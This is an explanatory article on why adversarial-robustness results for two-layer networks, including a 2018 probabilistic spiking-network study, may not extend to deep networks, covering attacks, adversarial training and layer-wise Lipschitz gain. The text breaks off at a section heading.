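# Why adversarial robustness results for shallow networks may not carry over to deep ones

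## What do "two-layer" and "robust" mean in these results?

A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to map an input such as a photograph to an output such as the name of an object. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a network keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. The change is called a perturbation, and an altered input that makes the network answer wrongly is called an adversarial example. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) credits the first demonstrations, both in 2013, to Szegedy and colleagues in computer vision and Biggio and colleagues in malware detection. Many of the later proofs and some of the experiments concern networks with only two layers. Networks in practical use have many more, so it matters which of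 those results also hold for deeper networks.

The alterations can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

### Budgets, attacks and defences

The perturbation must be limited, because an unlimited one could turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a bus. The limit is called the budget, ε, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. Under the l∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single input value, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the l2 norm, size is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other.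 For example, a 32-by-32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an l2 budget of 1.74 could instead change just three of those numbers from fully dark to fully bright.

Spiking networks receive binary pulses, so they need a different measure. *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran, 2018) counts the spikes that the attacker adds or removes. With 256 input neurons and eight time steps, a spike can occur in 2,048 places, so ten changes correspond to ε = 10/2048.

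Most attacks use the same calculus as training. Training starts from a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives a wrong answer for an input x with true label y, and follows its gradient with respect to the weights. An attack follows the gradient with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

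$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

A one-step attack can move every input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the result back within the budget if it has gone outside. Sharmin and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255; without that correction, a pixel could change by 14/255. The extra steps can fool a network that resisted a one-step attack. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) note in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that training against one-step attacks gives some protection against them but leaves networks vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

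Both methods are white-box attacks, which require the network's weights. Black-box attackers lack the weights, so they often craft adversarial examples on a substitute network in the hope that these also fool the target. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) scored 46% under white-box PGD and 64% under black-box attacks. Since a stronger attack might always exist, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst perturbation in the budget.

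The same paper gives the usual formulation of adversarial training, the defence that recurs throughout this literature:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, training runs PGD against the current weights on a batch of inputs, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples, and repeats with the next batch. If the true maximum were small for every input, no perturbation within the budget could do much harm, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient attacks would do no better, though they left open the possibility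 of rare, much worse points that gradients do not find.

### Worst-case and average sensitivity

Random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size, as a single linear neuron shows. Its output is the weighted sum w·x, so a perturbation η changes it by w·η. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each input by at most ε (an l∞ budget) raises the output most by giving each component of η the size ε and the sign of the matching weight. With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the output rises by εmn. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero and, for weights of similar magnitude, its typical size is about εm√n. For a handwritten MNIST digit with 784 pixels, the worst-case change is therefore about 28 times the typical change from random noise.

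In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise also hardly helped against adversarial examples. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training cut this to 17.9%, while training on random noise gave an error rate of 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Evidence that a deep network is insensitive to noise, or insensitive on average over all directions, therefore does not show that it is hard to attack.

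Goodfellow and colleagues also attributed deep networks' adversarial examples to this near-linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, because the networks it examines are more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. An attack built on a linear approximation can still succeed on such a network. The arithmetic above, which is exact for one neuron, is therefore still a hypothesis when applied to a stack of layers.

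Margin and the Lipschitz constant give a way to turn sensitivity into a guarantee. Take a classifier that decides by the sign of one output, f(x). Its margin at x is |f(x)|, the distance from the value zero at which the decision flips. Its Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so that

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le K\|\delta\|$$

for every input and every perturbation. It follows that no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the decision. The converse fails, because a large K means only that the function is steep somewhere, perhaps far from any realistic input. Nor does K mean much alone: doubling every output doubles both K and the margin and leaves the decisions exactly as they were.

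### Two networks with one name

A basic feed-forward network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = W_2 \, \varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix W₁ holds the weights between the inputs and a middle group of neurons, the hidden layer. The activation function φ bends each neuron's value; a common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. W₂ holds the weights to the output, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. A deeper network repeats the pattern:

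$$f(x) = W_L \, \varphi(W_{L-1} \cdots \varphi(W_1 x) \cdots)$$

with offsets left out. If φ were linear, the matrices would multiply out into a single one and the depth would be nominal.

There has never been one standard way to count layers. Bishop (2006), in the textbook chapter *Neural Networks*, notes that a network with one hidden layer may be called three-layer (counting groups of units), single-hidden-layer, or two-layer. Bishop recommends "two-layer" because the number of layers of adjustable weights determines what a network can do. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, also count layers of weights and suggest stating the number of hidden layers.

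The theory papers mostly follow this convention. The network that Bubeck and colleagues study is

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1 \varphi(w_1 \cdot x) + \cdots + a_k \varphi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

with k hidden neurons, weights w into them and weights a out of them. But the "two-layer" spiking network of Bagheri and colleagues has only input neurons and output neurons, one output per class, with nothing in between. This was no slip. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, also write of two-layer spiking networks "without hidden units". And *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) uses "two layers" as shorthand for two hidden layers.

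| Hidden layers | Weight layers | Where it goes by "two-layer" or "two layers" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Bagheri and colleagues; Neftci and colleagues |
| 1 | 2 | Bubeck and colleagues; Bishop |
| 2 | 3 | *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* |

Adding a first hidden layer greatly changes what a network can represent and how hard it is to train. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a shallow linear model cannot be flat around each training point and still give different answers at different points. A network with one hidden layer can do both, given enough neurons, because it can approximate essentially any continuous function. So if an attack succeeds against a linear model, the model may have no robust weights to find, whereas a network with a hidden layer may have robust weights that training missed. According to *Theoretical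 properties of the global optimizer of two layer neural network* (2017), gradient methods provably reach the best weights of a network without hidden layers under a range of assumptions, but training even two hidden neurons with step activations is NP-complete, which means it is in the worst case as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

From here on, depth means the number of weight layers. A "two-layer network" has one hidden layer and two weight layers. The 2018 spiking network has one weight layer.

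### The spiking neuron

A spiking neural network (SNN) passes binary pulses, or spikes, between neurons over a series of time steps. The sequence of ones and zeros from one neuron is its spike train. Each neuron keeps a running sum of its inputs, the membrane potential V, which in the simple version that Sharmin and colleagues use obeys

$$V(t+1) = \lambda V(t) + \sum_i w_i x_i(t)$$

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if input neuron i fires at step t and 0 otherwise, and a leak factor λ below 1 makes older input fade. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and an input with weight 0.6 fires twice in a row. V rises to 0.6, then to 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, and the neuron fires. Without the earlier spike, V reaches only 0.6 and the neuron doesn't fire. Changing one input spike either leaves this neuron's output unchanged or changes it by at least one spike.

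That all-or-nothing response makes it hard to compute a useful gradient. The output is a step function of V, and Neftci and colleagues explain that its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined. The chain rule multiplies by this derivative at every neuron, so the gradient vanishes. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which is computed as though the step were a smooth slope, while the network still runs with real spikes. This approach is still current; *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), for example, examines how to define the surrogate when the network also learns its thresholds.

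Gradient-based attacks on spiking networks need surrogate gradients, just as training does. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, found that surrogate gradients are generally not the gradients of any surrogate loss, even though training with them works well. This is a weakness for an attack, because a spiking network may resist an attack that uses a misleading gradient but still be vulnerable to one that uses a better gradient.

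The 2018 network avoided the problem because its neurons fire at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with the membrane potential, so the likelihood of a desired output has an exact gradient. Gygax and Zenke observe that this kind of likelihood training works well only without hidden units, which may be partly why the 2018 study used only one weight layer.

### Why theorists start with two layers

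*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) calls two-layer networks the simplest models in deep learning theory and among the most popular. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) show in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, with standard losses, the training problem is convex in the output weights, so it has no false minima when only those weights are trained, but it is not convex in the hidden weights. Two-layer networks are simple because they add only this non-convexity to a problem that mathematicians already understand.

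There are several ways to reduce that difficulty. One is to freeze the hidden weights at random values, which leaves a linear model. Another is to make the network so wide, with a suitable scaling, that its weights barely move from their random starting values. This is called lazy training, and the network then behaves almost linearly in its weights. A third, the mean-field view, treats the hidden neurons as samples from a distribution and follows how training changes that distribution. In this view, the network does learn new features. Fang and colleagues report that lazy-training results extend to deep networks fairly easily, but the extended model is still linear and makes little use of its layers. The more realistic mean-field view is much harder to extend. Deep linear networks, which *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) includes in its survey, are another simplification that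 keeps the depth but gives up the non-linearity. Many robustness theorems avoid training altogether and analyse networks with random weights.

Depth still matters, because adding a layer can change a result qualitatively. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* estimates how many training examples a network needs before it learns any feature of its task. With one hidden layer, a number proportional to the input dimension d can be enough, but with two, in the setting it analyses, the network learns no features until the number reaches the order of d², when both layers start to learn together. This result concerns learning, not robustness.

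### What could carry over

A claim that a shallow result "holds for deep networks" may be about whether adversarial examples exist, how large a perturbation they need, or whether a defence works. One of these can hold without the others. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that adversarial examples exist for random networks of constant depth with a wide variety of widths. Bubeck and colleagues had already proved this for two layers.

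An earlier proof had shown that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, but it needed larger perturbations than necessary. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduces the l2 distance to the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of values in it. This is essentially the minimum. For an image of 3,072 numbers, it is about 1/55 of the input's length, ignoring constants. However, the proof treats the number of layers as fixed and lets the constants depend on it, so it does not show whether adding layers makes the required perturbation larger or smaller.

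Theorems about random weights are also of little use for understanding defences, because defences act through training. At initialisation, a deep network's adversarial examples could be as close to its inputs as a shallow network's, but adversarial training could then help the deep network either more or less than the shallow one. Bagheri and colleagues found that adversarial training helped their network with one weight layer, and wrote that generalising their results to multi-layer networks would take more work.

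## What did the first study of a two-layer spiking network find?

Bagheri and colleagues say they were the first to study how sensitive spiking networks are to adversarial examples. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that changing ten of the 2,048 binary values in an input could bring accuracy on a two-digit task below chance. Adversarial training raised it to 87%. Their network had a single weight layer, and much of their method depends on there being only one.

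### The network

The images come from USPS, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 16 × 16 pixels, so the network has 256 input neurons, one per pixel. It has one output neuron per digit, and every input neuron connects to every output neuron. Bagheri and colleagues used four digits (1, 5, 7 and 9) and T = 16 time steps to compare ways of encoding and decoding. They used only 5 and 7, with T = 8, to study adversarial training.

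An image must be converted to spikes before the network can process it. With rate encoding, a pixel's value sets the probability, from 0 to 1/2, that its input neuron fires at each step. The neuron for a pixel at the maximum value therefore fires about four times in eight steps. With time encoding, every input neuron fires exactly once. It fires at the first step for the highest pixel value, at the last step for the lowest, and at a proportional time in between for other values.

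The membrane potential of output neuron i at time t is

$$u_{i,t} = \sum_{j=1}^{256} \alpha_{j,i}^{\top}\, \mathbf{x}_{j,\,t-\tau}^{\,t-1} \;+\; \beta_i^{\top}\, \mathbf{y}_{i,\,t-\tau'}^{\,t-1} \;+\; \gamma_i$$

Here **x** is the list of zeros and ones that input neuron j sent over the last τ steps. The synaptic kernel α has one weight for a spike one step ago, another for a spike two steps ago, and so on. The feedback kernel β does the same for the neuron's own recent spikes **y**, and γ is a constant offset. Each kernel is a weighted sum of a few fixed, bump-shaped curves, and training adjusts the weights of the curves.

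The neuron then fires at random, with probability

$$P(y_{i,t} = 1) = \sigma(u_{i,t}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_{i,t}}}$$

Statisticians call this a Bernoulli generalised linear model (GLM). "Bernoulli" means that the outcome is either 0 or 1. It is the same model as logistic regression, applied afresh at every time step to the recent spikes. The log-probability of a whole output spike train is a sum over the steps:

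$$\log p(\mathbf{y}_i \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y_{i,t} \log \sigma(u_{i,t}) + (1-y_{i,t}) \log (1-\sigma(u_{i,t})) \,\big]$$

The network also needs a rule for turning output spikes into an answer. Rate decoding picks the output neuron with the most spikes. First-to-spike decoding picks the one that fires first, so the network can answer before all T steps have run. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Training Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks with First-to-Spike Decoding* (2017), showed how to train this network for first-to-spike decoding, with the aim of making decisions faster and with less computation.

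Training maximises the likelihood of a desired output. For rate decoding, the desired output is one spike after every three silent steps from the correct neuron, and silence from all the others. With T = 8 that is only two spikes, so a small change in the output can reverse the decision. First-to-spike decoding has no single target pattern. Training instead maximises the total probability that the correct neuron c fires first, which is the sum over t of

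$$p_t = \sigma(u_{c,t}) \prod_{t'<t} \big(1-\sigma(u_{c,t'})\big) \prod_{i \neq c} \prod_{t' \le t} \big(1-\sigma(u_{i,t'})\big)$$

In words, the correct neuron fires at step t after staying silent until then, and the other neurons have stayed silent throughout.

### The attack

The attacker has white-box access, knows the encoding and decoding, and edits the encoded spike trains, not the image. A remove attack can only delete spikes, an add attack can only insert them, and a flip attack can do both.

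The search works greedily, one spike at a time:

1. Compute the likelihood of every wrong class and take the least likely one as the target.
2. Try each permitted single change to the input, and keep the one that most raises the target's likelihood.
3. Repeat step 2 on the altered input until the budget runs out.

An exhaustive search would be infeasible because there are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose ten positions out of 2,048. The greedy search needs only about 20,000 likelihood evaluations, but it can miss combinations of spikes that only work together. Targeting the least likely digit may also make the four-digit networks look more robust than they are, because that digit could take more flips to reach than the second most likely one. This doesn't affect the two-digit networks, which have only one wrong class.

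Adversarial training used the same greedy attack. The training adversary had its own budget, and Bagheri and colleagues could also restrict it to the first few time steps, which reduces the computation the search needs.

### Accuracy under attack

After the network received standard training on four digits, adversarial changes did far more damage than the same number of random ones, and flip attacks did the most. A neuron's potential is a weighted sum of its input spikes, so we would expect this gap between adversarial and random changes from the arithmetic for a single linear neuron.

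First-to-spike decoding was more robust than rate decoding to added and flipped spikes, but less robust to removed ones. Bagheri and colleagues attribute its robustness to the training objective, which treats any output pattern in which the right neuron fires first as correct, whereas rate decoding trains towards one particular pattern. Removing well-chosen spikes can stop the right neuron from firing at all, which leaves first-to-spike decoding with no signal from that neuron.

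With first-to-spike decoding, time encoding was much less robust to attack than rate encoding. Time encoding gives each pixel only one spike, so removing it deletes all the information about that pixel. A time-encoded image contains 256 spikes, so five removals delete about 2% of them. Rate encoding usually gives a bright pixel several spikes, so losing one only makes the pixel look somewhat darker.

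The adversarial training results are for the digits 5 and 7, with eight time steps and rate decoding:

| Encoding | Flips at test time | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 of 2,048 | Standard | 45% |
| Rate | 10 of 2,048 | Adversarial, 10 flips | 87% |
| Time | 5 of 2,048 | Standard | 34.2% |
| Time | 5 of 2,048 | Adversarial, 5 flips, first step only | 60.3% |
| Time | 5 of 2,048 | Adversarial, 5 flips, any step | 77.5% |

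Chance is 50% in these runs, so accuracies of 45% and 34.2% mean that the attack reversed more than half of the decisions, and 60.3% is about ten points better than guessing. The 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported under PGD is a far better result than the 45% here, because chance with ten classes is 10%. Judging by the table, time encoding seems to be weaker under rate decoding too, since five flips harmed it more than ten harmed rate encoding.

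Training against an adversary confined to the first step helped, which is a little surprising. One likely reason is that a spike at the first step has the most later steps left to influence the output. Simulating that adversary also takes one eighth of the compute, because each flip has 256 candidate positions instead of 2,048.

Larger training budgets gave more robustness but required more computation. Training also helped when the test budget differed from the training budget, and networks trained on flip attacks also resisted remove attacks. Flip attacks can already remove spikes, so this last result is only limited evidence that robustness transfers between attacks. The test attack used the same greedy search as the training attack, so a better search might lower the 87%. The gain may also be smaller on ten digits than on two.

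### What the missing hidden layer makes easy

Under rate decoding, the training loss is convex, because the potential is linear in the weights and the negative log-probability above is a convex function of the potential. A deep network might do poorly under attack because training got stuck at bad weights. With a convex loss, the 45% is more likely due to the kind of solution that maximum-likelihood training favours, although Bagheri and colleagues stopped training early, so their weights were not exactly optimal.

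Ideal adversarial training would also be convex, because the loss is convex in the weights for any fixed perturbation and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The actual procedure differs because the greedy attack raises the likelihood of the wrong digit instead of directly maximising the loss on the right one. It still starts from a much easier problem than adversarial training in a network with hidden neurons. Convexity depends on the decoding as well as the number of layers. With first-to-spike decoding, the objective is not concave even in this network, so training can end at a local optimum.

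The attacker also benefits, because every quantity in the likelihood is known for a given input and desired output. The attacker can therefore score each candidate flip exactly, without relying on a surrogate gradient that could be inaccurate and send the search in the wrong direction.

The effects of flips also add up in the potential. Suppose an output neuron has a potential of 0 at three successive steps, so that it fires with probability 0.5 at each. One input spike contributes through a kernel with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If the attacker removes that spike, the changes are:

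| Steps after the removed spike | Potential | Firing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → −0.8 | 0.50 → 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 → −0.4 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 → −0.2 | 0.50 → 0.45 |

The expected number of spikes over the three steps falls from 1.5 to about 1.16. If the attacker removes a second spike with the same timing and kernel, the first potential drops to −1.6 and the probability to 0.17. The size of each drop in potential doesn't depend on which other spikes the attacker has changed.

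The feedback kernel complicates this additivity. When the network runs freely, losing an output spike changes the neuron's own later potentials. The attacker's calculation avoids this by fixing the output in advance. With rate decoding, the output is set to the desired spike train, and with first-to-spike decoding, it is set to silence up to the decision. The additivity is therefore exact in the likelihood that the attacker computes.

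### What a hidden layer would change

In the 2018 network, the data specify every spike during training. The image supplies the input spikes and the label supplies the desired output spikes. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) calls such a network fully observed. With even one hidden layer it becomes partially observed, because nothing in the data specifies when the hidden neurons should fire. Their spikes are random variables that training has to average over:

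$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\mathbf{h}} p(\mathbf{y}, \mathbf{h} \mid \mathbf{x})$$

The sum runs over every possible pattern of hidden spikes **h**. Jang and Simeone (2020) point out in *Multi-Sample Online Learning for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* that H hidden neurons over T steps have 2^(HT) such patterns. The smallest network with hidden neurons in their experiments has four of them and runs for 80 steps, which gives 2³²⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁶. They therefore run the network several times, record the hidden spikes it happens to produce, and weight each run by how probable those spikes made the desired output.

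The greedy attack would need the same kind of estimate. With 20 runs per candidate, choosing ten flips among 2,048 positions would take about 410,000 runs of the network for each image, and adversarial training would repeat this for every training example. The estimates would also be noisy, and because many candidate flips differ only slightly in effect, the attack could often pick the wrong one. It would then do less damage, and the network would look more robust than it is.

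A hidden layer would also break the additivity. Suppose the neuron that loses the input spike in the example above is a hidden one. Its firing probability at the first step drops from 0.50 to 0.31. With the same random draws, it loses its own spike in 19% of runs, and nothing changes at that step in the other 81%. Now suppose an output neuron has a potential of 0 if the hidden neuron fires and −2 if it doesn't. In runs where the hidden spike disappears, the output neuron's firing probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Averaged over all runs, it falls from 0.31 to 0.24. This average effect is smaller than in the direct connection, but it comes entirely from the 19% of runs where the hidden spike disappears, and a different weight could easily make it larger.

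A lost hidden spike can affect every output neuron that receives it. It can also alter the hidden neuron's own later spikes through the feedback kernel, which changes later outputs. The effect of an early flip therefore depends on what the rest of the network does afterwards, and the attacker cannot determine it from a kernel.

### Probabilistic networks with hidden neurons

Bagheri and colleagues had left multi-layer networks to later work, and methods for building them soon appeared. *An Introduction to Spiking Neural Networks* (2018) gives a learning rule for hidden neurons that rewards hidden spike patterns when they make the desired output likely, although its classification example has only two layers of neurons. By 2019 Bagheri had designed multi-layer probabilistic networks for learning without labels, but Bagheri's publication list from around that time includes no paper on attacking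 a multi-layer network.

Jang and Simeone trained networks with 4 to 500 hidden neurons on recordings of moving digits from an event camera, a sensor that encodes changes in brightness as spikes. They did not attack the networks, but they tested a technique that might look like a defence, in which the network runs several times on the same input and the majority vote decides the answer. With four hidden neurons and brief training, this raised accuracy on the digits 0 and 1 from 90.9% with one run to 97.2% with 20.

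Voting across runs removes errors that come from the network's own randomness, but only if each run is more likely to be right than wrong. If an adversarial perturbation makes a single run wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 21 independent runs is wrong about 83% of the time. The "more robust" decisions that Jang and Simeone describe are robust to noise, but voting would help an attacker who can push the error rate above one half.

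*Is Spiking Secure?* (2019), by other researchers, reports the first attack of its type on a spiking deep belief network, a multi-layer classifier that builds on Boltzmann machines. Because this model differs from the GLM network, the result doesn't show what happens when the 2018 network gains a hidden layer.

*Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Ma, Yan and Tang, 2023) is the closest test of depth. They added Gaussian noise to the membrane potential of every neuron, which makes firing probabilistic, and trained deep networks, including versions of the standard image classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-19. They attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, using FGSM and a 30-step optimisation with an l2 limit on the perturbation. The noisy networks were consistently more accurate under attack than matching networks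 without noise. On CIFAR-100 under FGSM, the accuracy of the noiseless networks fell steeply as the allowed perturbation grew.

Ma and colleagues also randomly flipped spikes inside the networks. On an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, the noisy ResNet-19 was 4.5% more accurate than the noiseless one when each spike had a 1% chance of being flipped, and 46.3% more accurate when the chance was 4%. So a deep probabilistic network can tolerate a fair number of errors in its hidden spikes, at least when the errors are random rather than adversarial.

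The attack results are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues explain that the exact gradient of the expected loss is intractable in these networks, so they estimate it by sampling spikes and approximating how the loss would change if each one flipped. The estimate has the same form as a surrogate gradient. An attacker who uses it does not have the exact likelihoods that were available in the 2018 study. Each gradient also depends on the noise in that run, and the description of the attacks does not mention averaging over repeated runs, which could have made the attacks stronger. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from the difficulty of the attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, also make firing probabilistic in deep networks, as part of a defence for networks trained with surrogate gradients.

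Neither line of work repeats the 2018 experiment with hidden neurons. Bagheri and colleagues changed input spikes, but Ma and colleagues changed pixels and trained without adversarial examples. Nobody seems to have published a test of the greedy spike attack on a likelihood-trained network with a hidden layer, so it remains unknown whether adversarial training would help such a network as much as it helped the one with a single weight layer.

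## How does a small input change grow or shrink from layer to layer?

In a network with one weight layer, a perturbation acts on the output directly. In a deeper network, each layer may stretch the perturbation, shrink it or change its direction before passing it on.

### From one layer to the next

Write x₀ for the input and xₗ for the neurons' values after layer l, and add a perturbation δ₀ to the input. The difference it makes after layer l is

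$$\delta_l = \varphi\big(W_l (x_{l-1} + \delta_{l-1}) + b_l\big) - \varphi\big(W_l x_{l-1} + b_l\big)$$

Suppose that φ is ReLU and that the perturbation is too small to switch any neuron on or off. Then

$$\delta_l = D_l W_l \, \delta_{l-1}$$

where Dₗ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each silent one. Repeating this step gives the change in the output:

$$W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1 \, \delta_0$$

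The matrices D depend on the input, so the same perturbation can grow on one image and shrink on another.

The layer gain is the ratio ‖δₗ‖/‖δₗ₋₁‖. It can't exceed the operator norm ‖Wₗ‖, the largest factor by which the matrix Wₗ stretches any vector, because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. Multiplying the norms together bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network:

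$$K \le \|W_L\| \cdot \|W_{L-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|$$

This argument dates from the start of research on adversarial examples. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who offered the bound's large values as a preliminary explanation for adversarial examples.

Depth matters here because gains compound:

| Gain per layer | After 2 layers | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
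|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 2.83 | 8 | 33,000 | 4 × 10²² |

With two layers, gains of 1.1 and 0.9 per layer lead to fairly similar results. With fifty, the results differ by a factor of more than 20,000. An imprecise constant factor per layer is therefore acceptable in an analysis of a two-layer network, but not in an analysis of a deep one.

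### Why the product bound is usually far too large

The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1/3, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has an operator norm of 3, so the bound is 9. But together they return any positive input unchanged, so the true gain is 1.

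Large random networks show the same gap. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks with N neurons per hidden layer and Gaussian weights of variance 2/N. A perturbation δ changes a neuron's weighted sum by an amount whose average square is 2‖δ‖²/N. About half of the N neurons output zero, so the squared length of the new perturbation averages ‖δ‖², and a typical perturbation keeps its size. But the operator norm of a large square matrix of this kind is about 2√2, or 2.83, so multiplying the norms of ten such layers gives an upper bound on growth of about 33,000.

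The true worst case is much closer to the typical one, at least for networks where it has been proved. Geuchen and colleagues show that with one hidden layer and output weights of variance 1, the Lipschitz constant is of the order of √d, where d is the number of input values, regardless of the network's width. A small input change in a random direction moves the output by roughly the length of that change, so a change of the same length in the worst direction moves it about √d times as far, or about 55 times for an image of 3,072 numbers.

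Their results are less complete for networks with more hidden layers. They prove that the constant is still at least √d/4 when the width is at least on the order of d times the square of the number of hidden layers, but their upper bound contains a factor of 2√2 for every hidden layer. They cite an earlier upper bound that avoids this factor and gives √d up to logarithmic factors, but it requires all offsets to be zero and the width to exceed roughly d⁴. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that means about 4 × 10¹¹ neurons in each layer. So for random networks of any realistic width, these theorems don't settle whether the worst-case sensitivity grows with depth.

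Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound for trained networks with the steepest slope they found at actual data points. That slope is a lower bound on K, so K lies between the two. On a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136 and the product bound was 389, and a search over a million points in the whole input region found a steepest slope of 144. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart after training. The product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training started.

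Khromov and Singh argue that the lower figure is more informative. They also measured slopes in ResNet-18, a smaller related network, at a million mixtures of the images where it was steepest, and the slopes less than doubled. This is good evidence about inputs that resemble the data, but it isn't a guarantee, because a steeper point could exist between the samples. The product bound gives a guarantee, but for an ordinary deep network the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful.

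### The mean-field condition

Mean-field theory describes what happens between the extremes. It assumes that layers are so wide that each neuron's weighted sum h follows a Gaussian distribution, and it tracks averages from layer to layer. With weights of variance σ²/N, the average squared gradient changes at each layer by the factor

$$\chi = \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(h)^2\big]$$

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) gives this recursion for gradients travelling backwards through the network. The same factor, χ, multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation travelling forwards at each layer. Perturbations grow if χ is above 1, shrink if it is below 1, and keep their size if it equals 1.

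For ReLU, the slope φ′ is 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ = σ²/2 and the balance point is σ² = 2. The gain per layer is √χ. A gain of 1.1 requires σ² = 2.42 and a gain of 0.9 requires σ² = 1.62, so changing the weight variance by about 20% produces the first or third row of the table above.

A small σ² makes a perturbation decay from layer to layer, but the training signal decays with it, so a designer cannot simply make a network robust this way. Kumano and colleagues note that a network is trainable only when χ is close to 1.

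A balanced network (χ = 1) can still have directions that amplify a change. The mean-field condition describes the typical gain along a direction fixed before the weights are drawn, but a white-box attacker chooses the direction afterwards. Even when the typical gain is 1, a single wide square layer stretches its worst direction by about 2.4 at a given input. With half of the neurons silent, this is slightly less than the 2.83 it would be if all of them were active.

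Conclusions drawn from the condition about the starting weights can also fail after training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of the digit task. Before training, the steepest measured slope fell with depth, roughly as depth to the power −2.5. After training, it rose roughly as the square of depth. A theorem that correctly predicts that deeper networks are smoother at random weights could therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect in the trained networks that people use.

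### Growth relative to the margin

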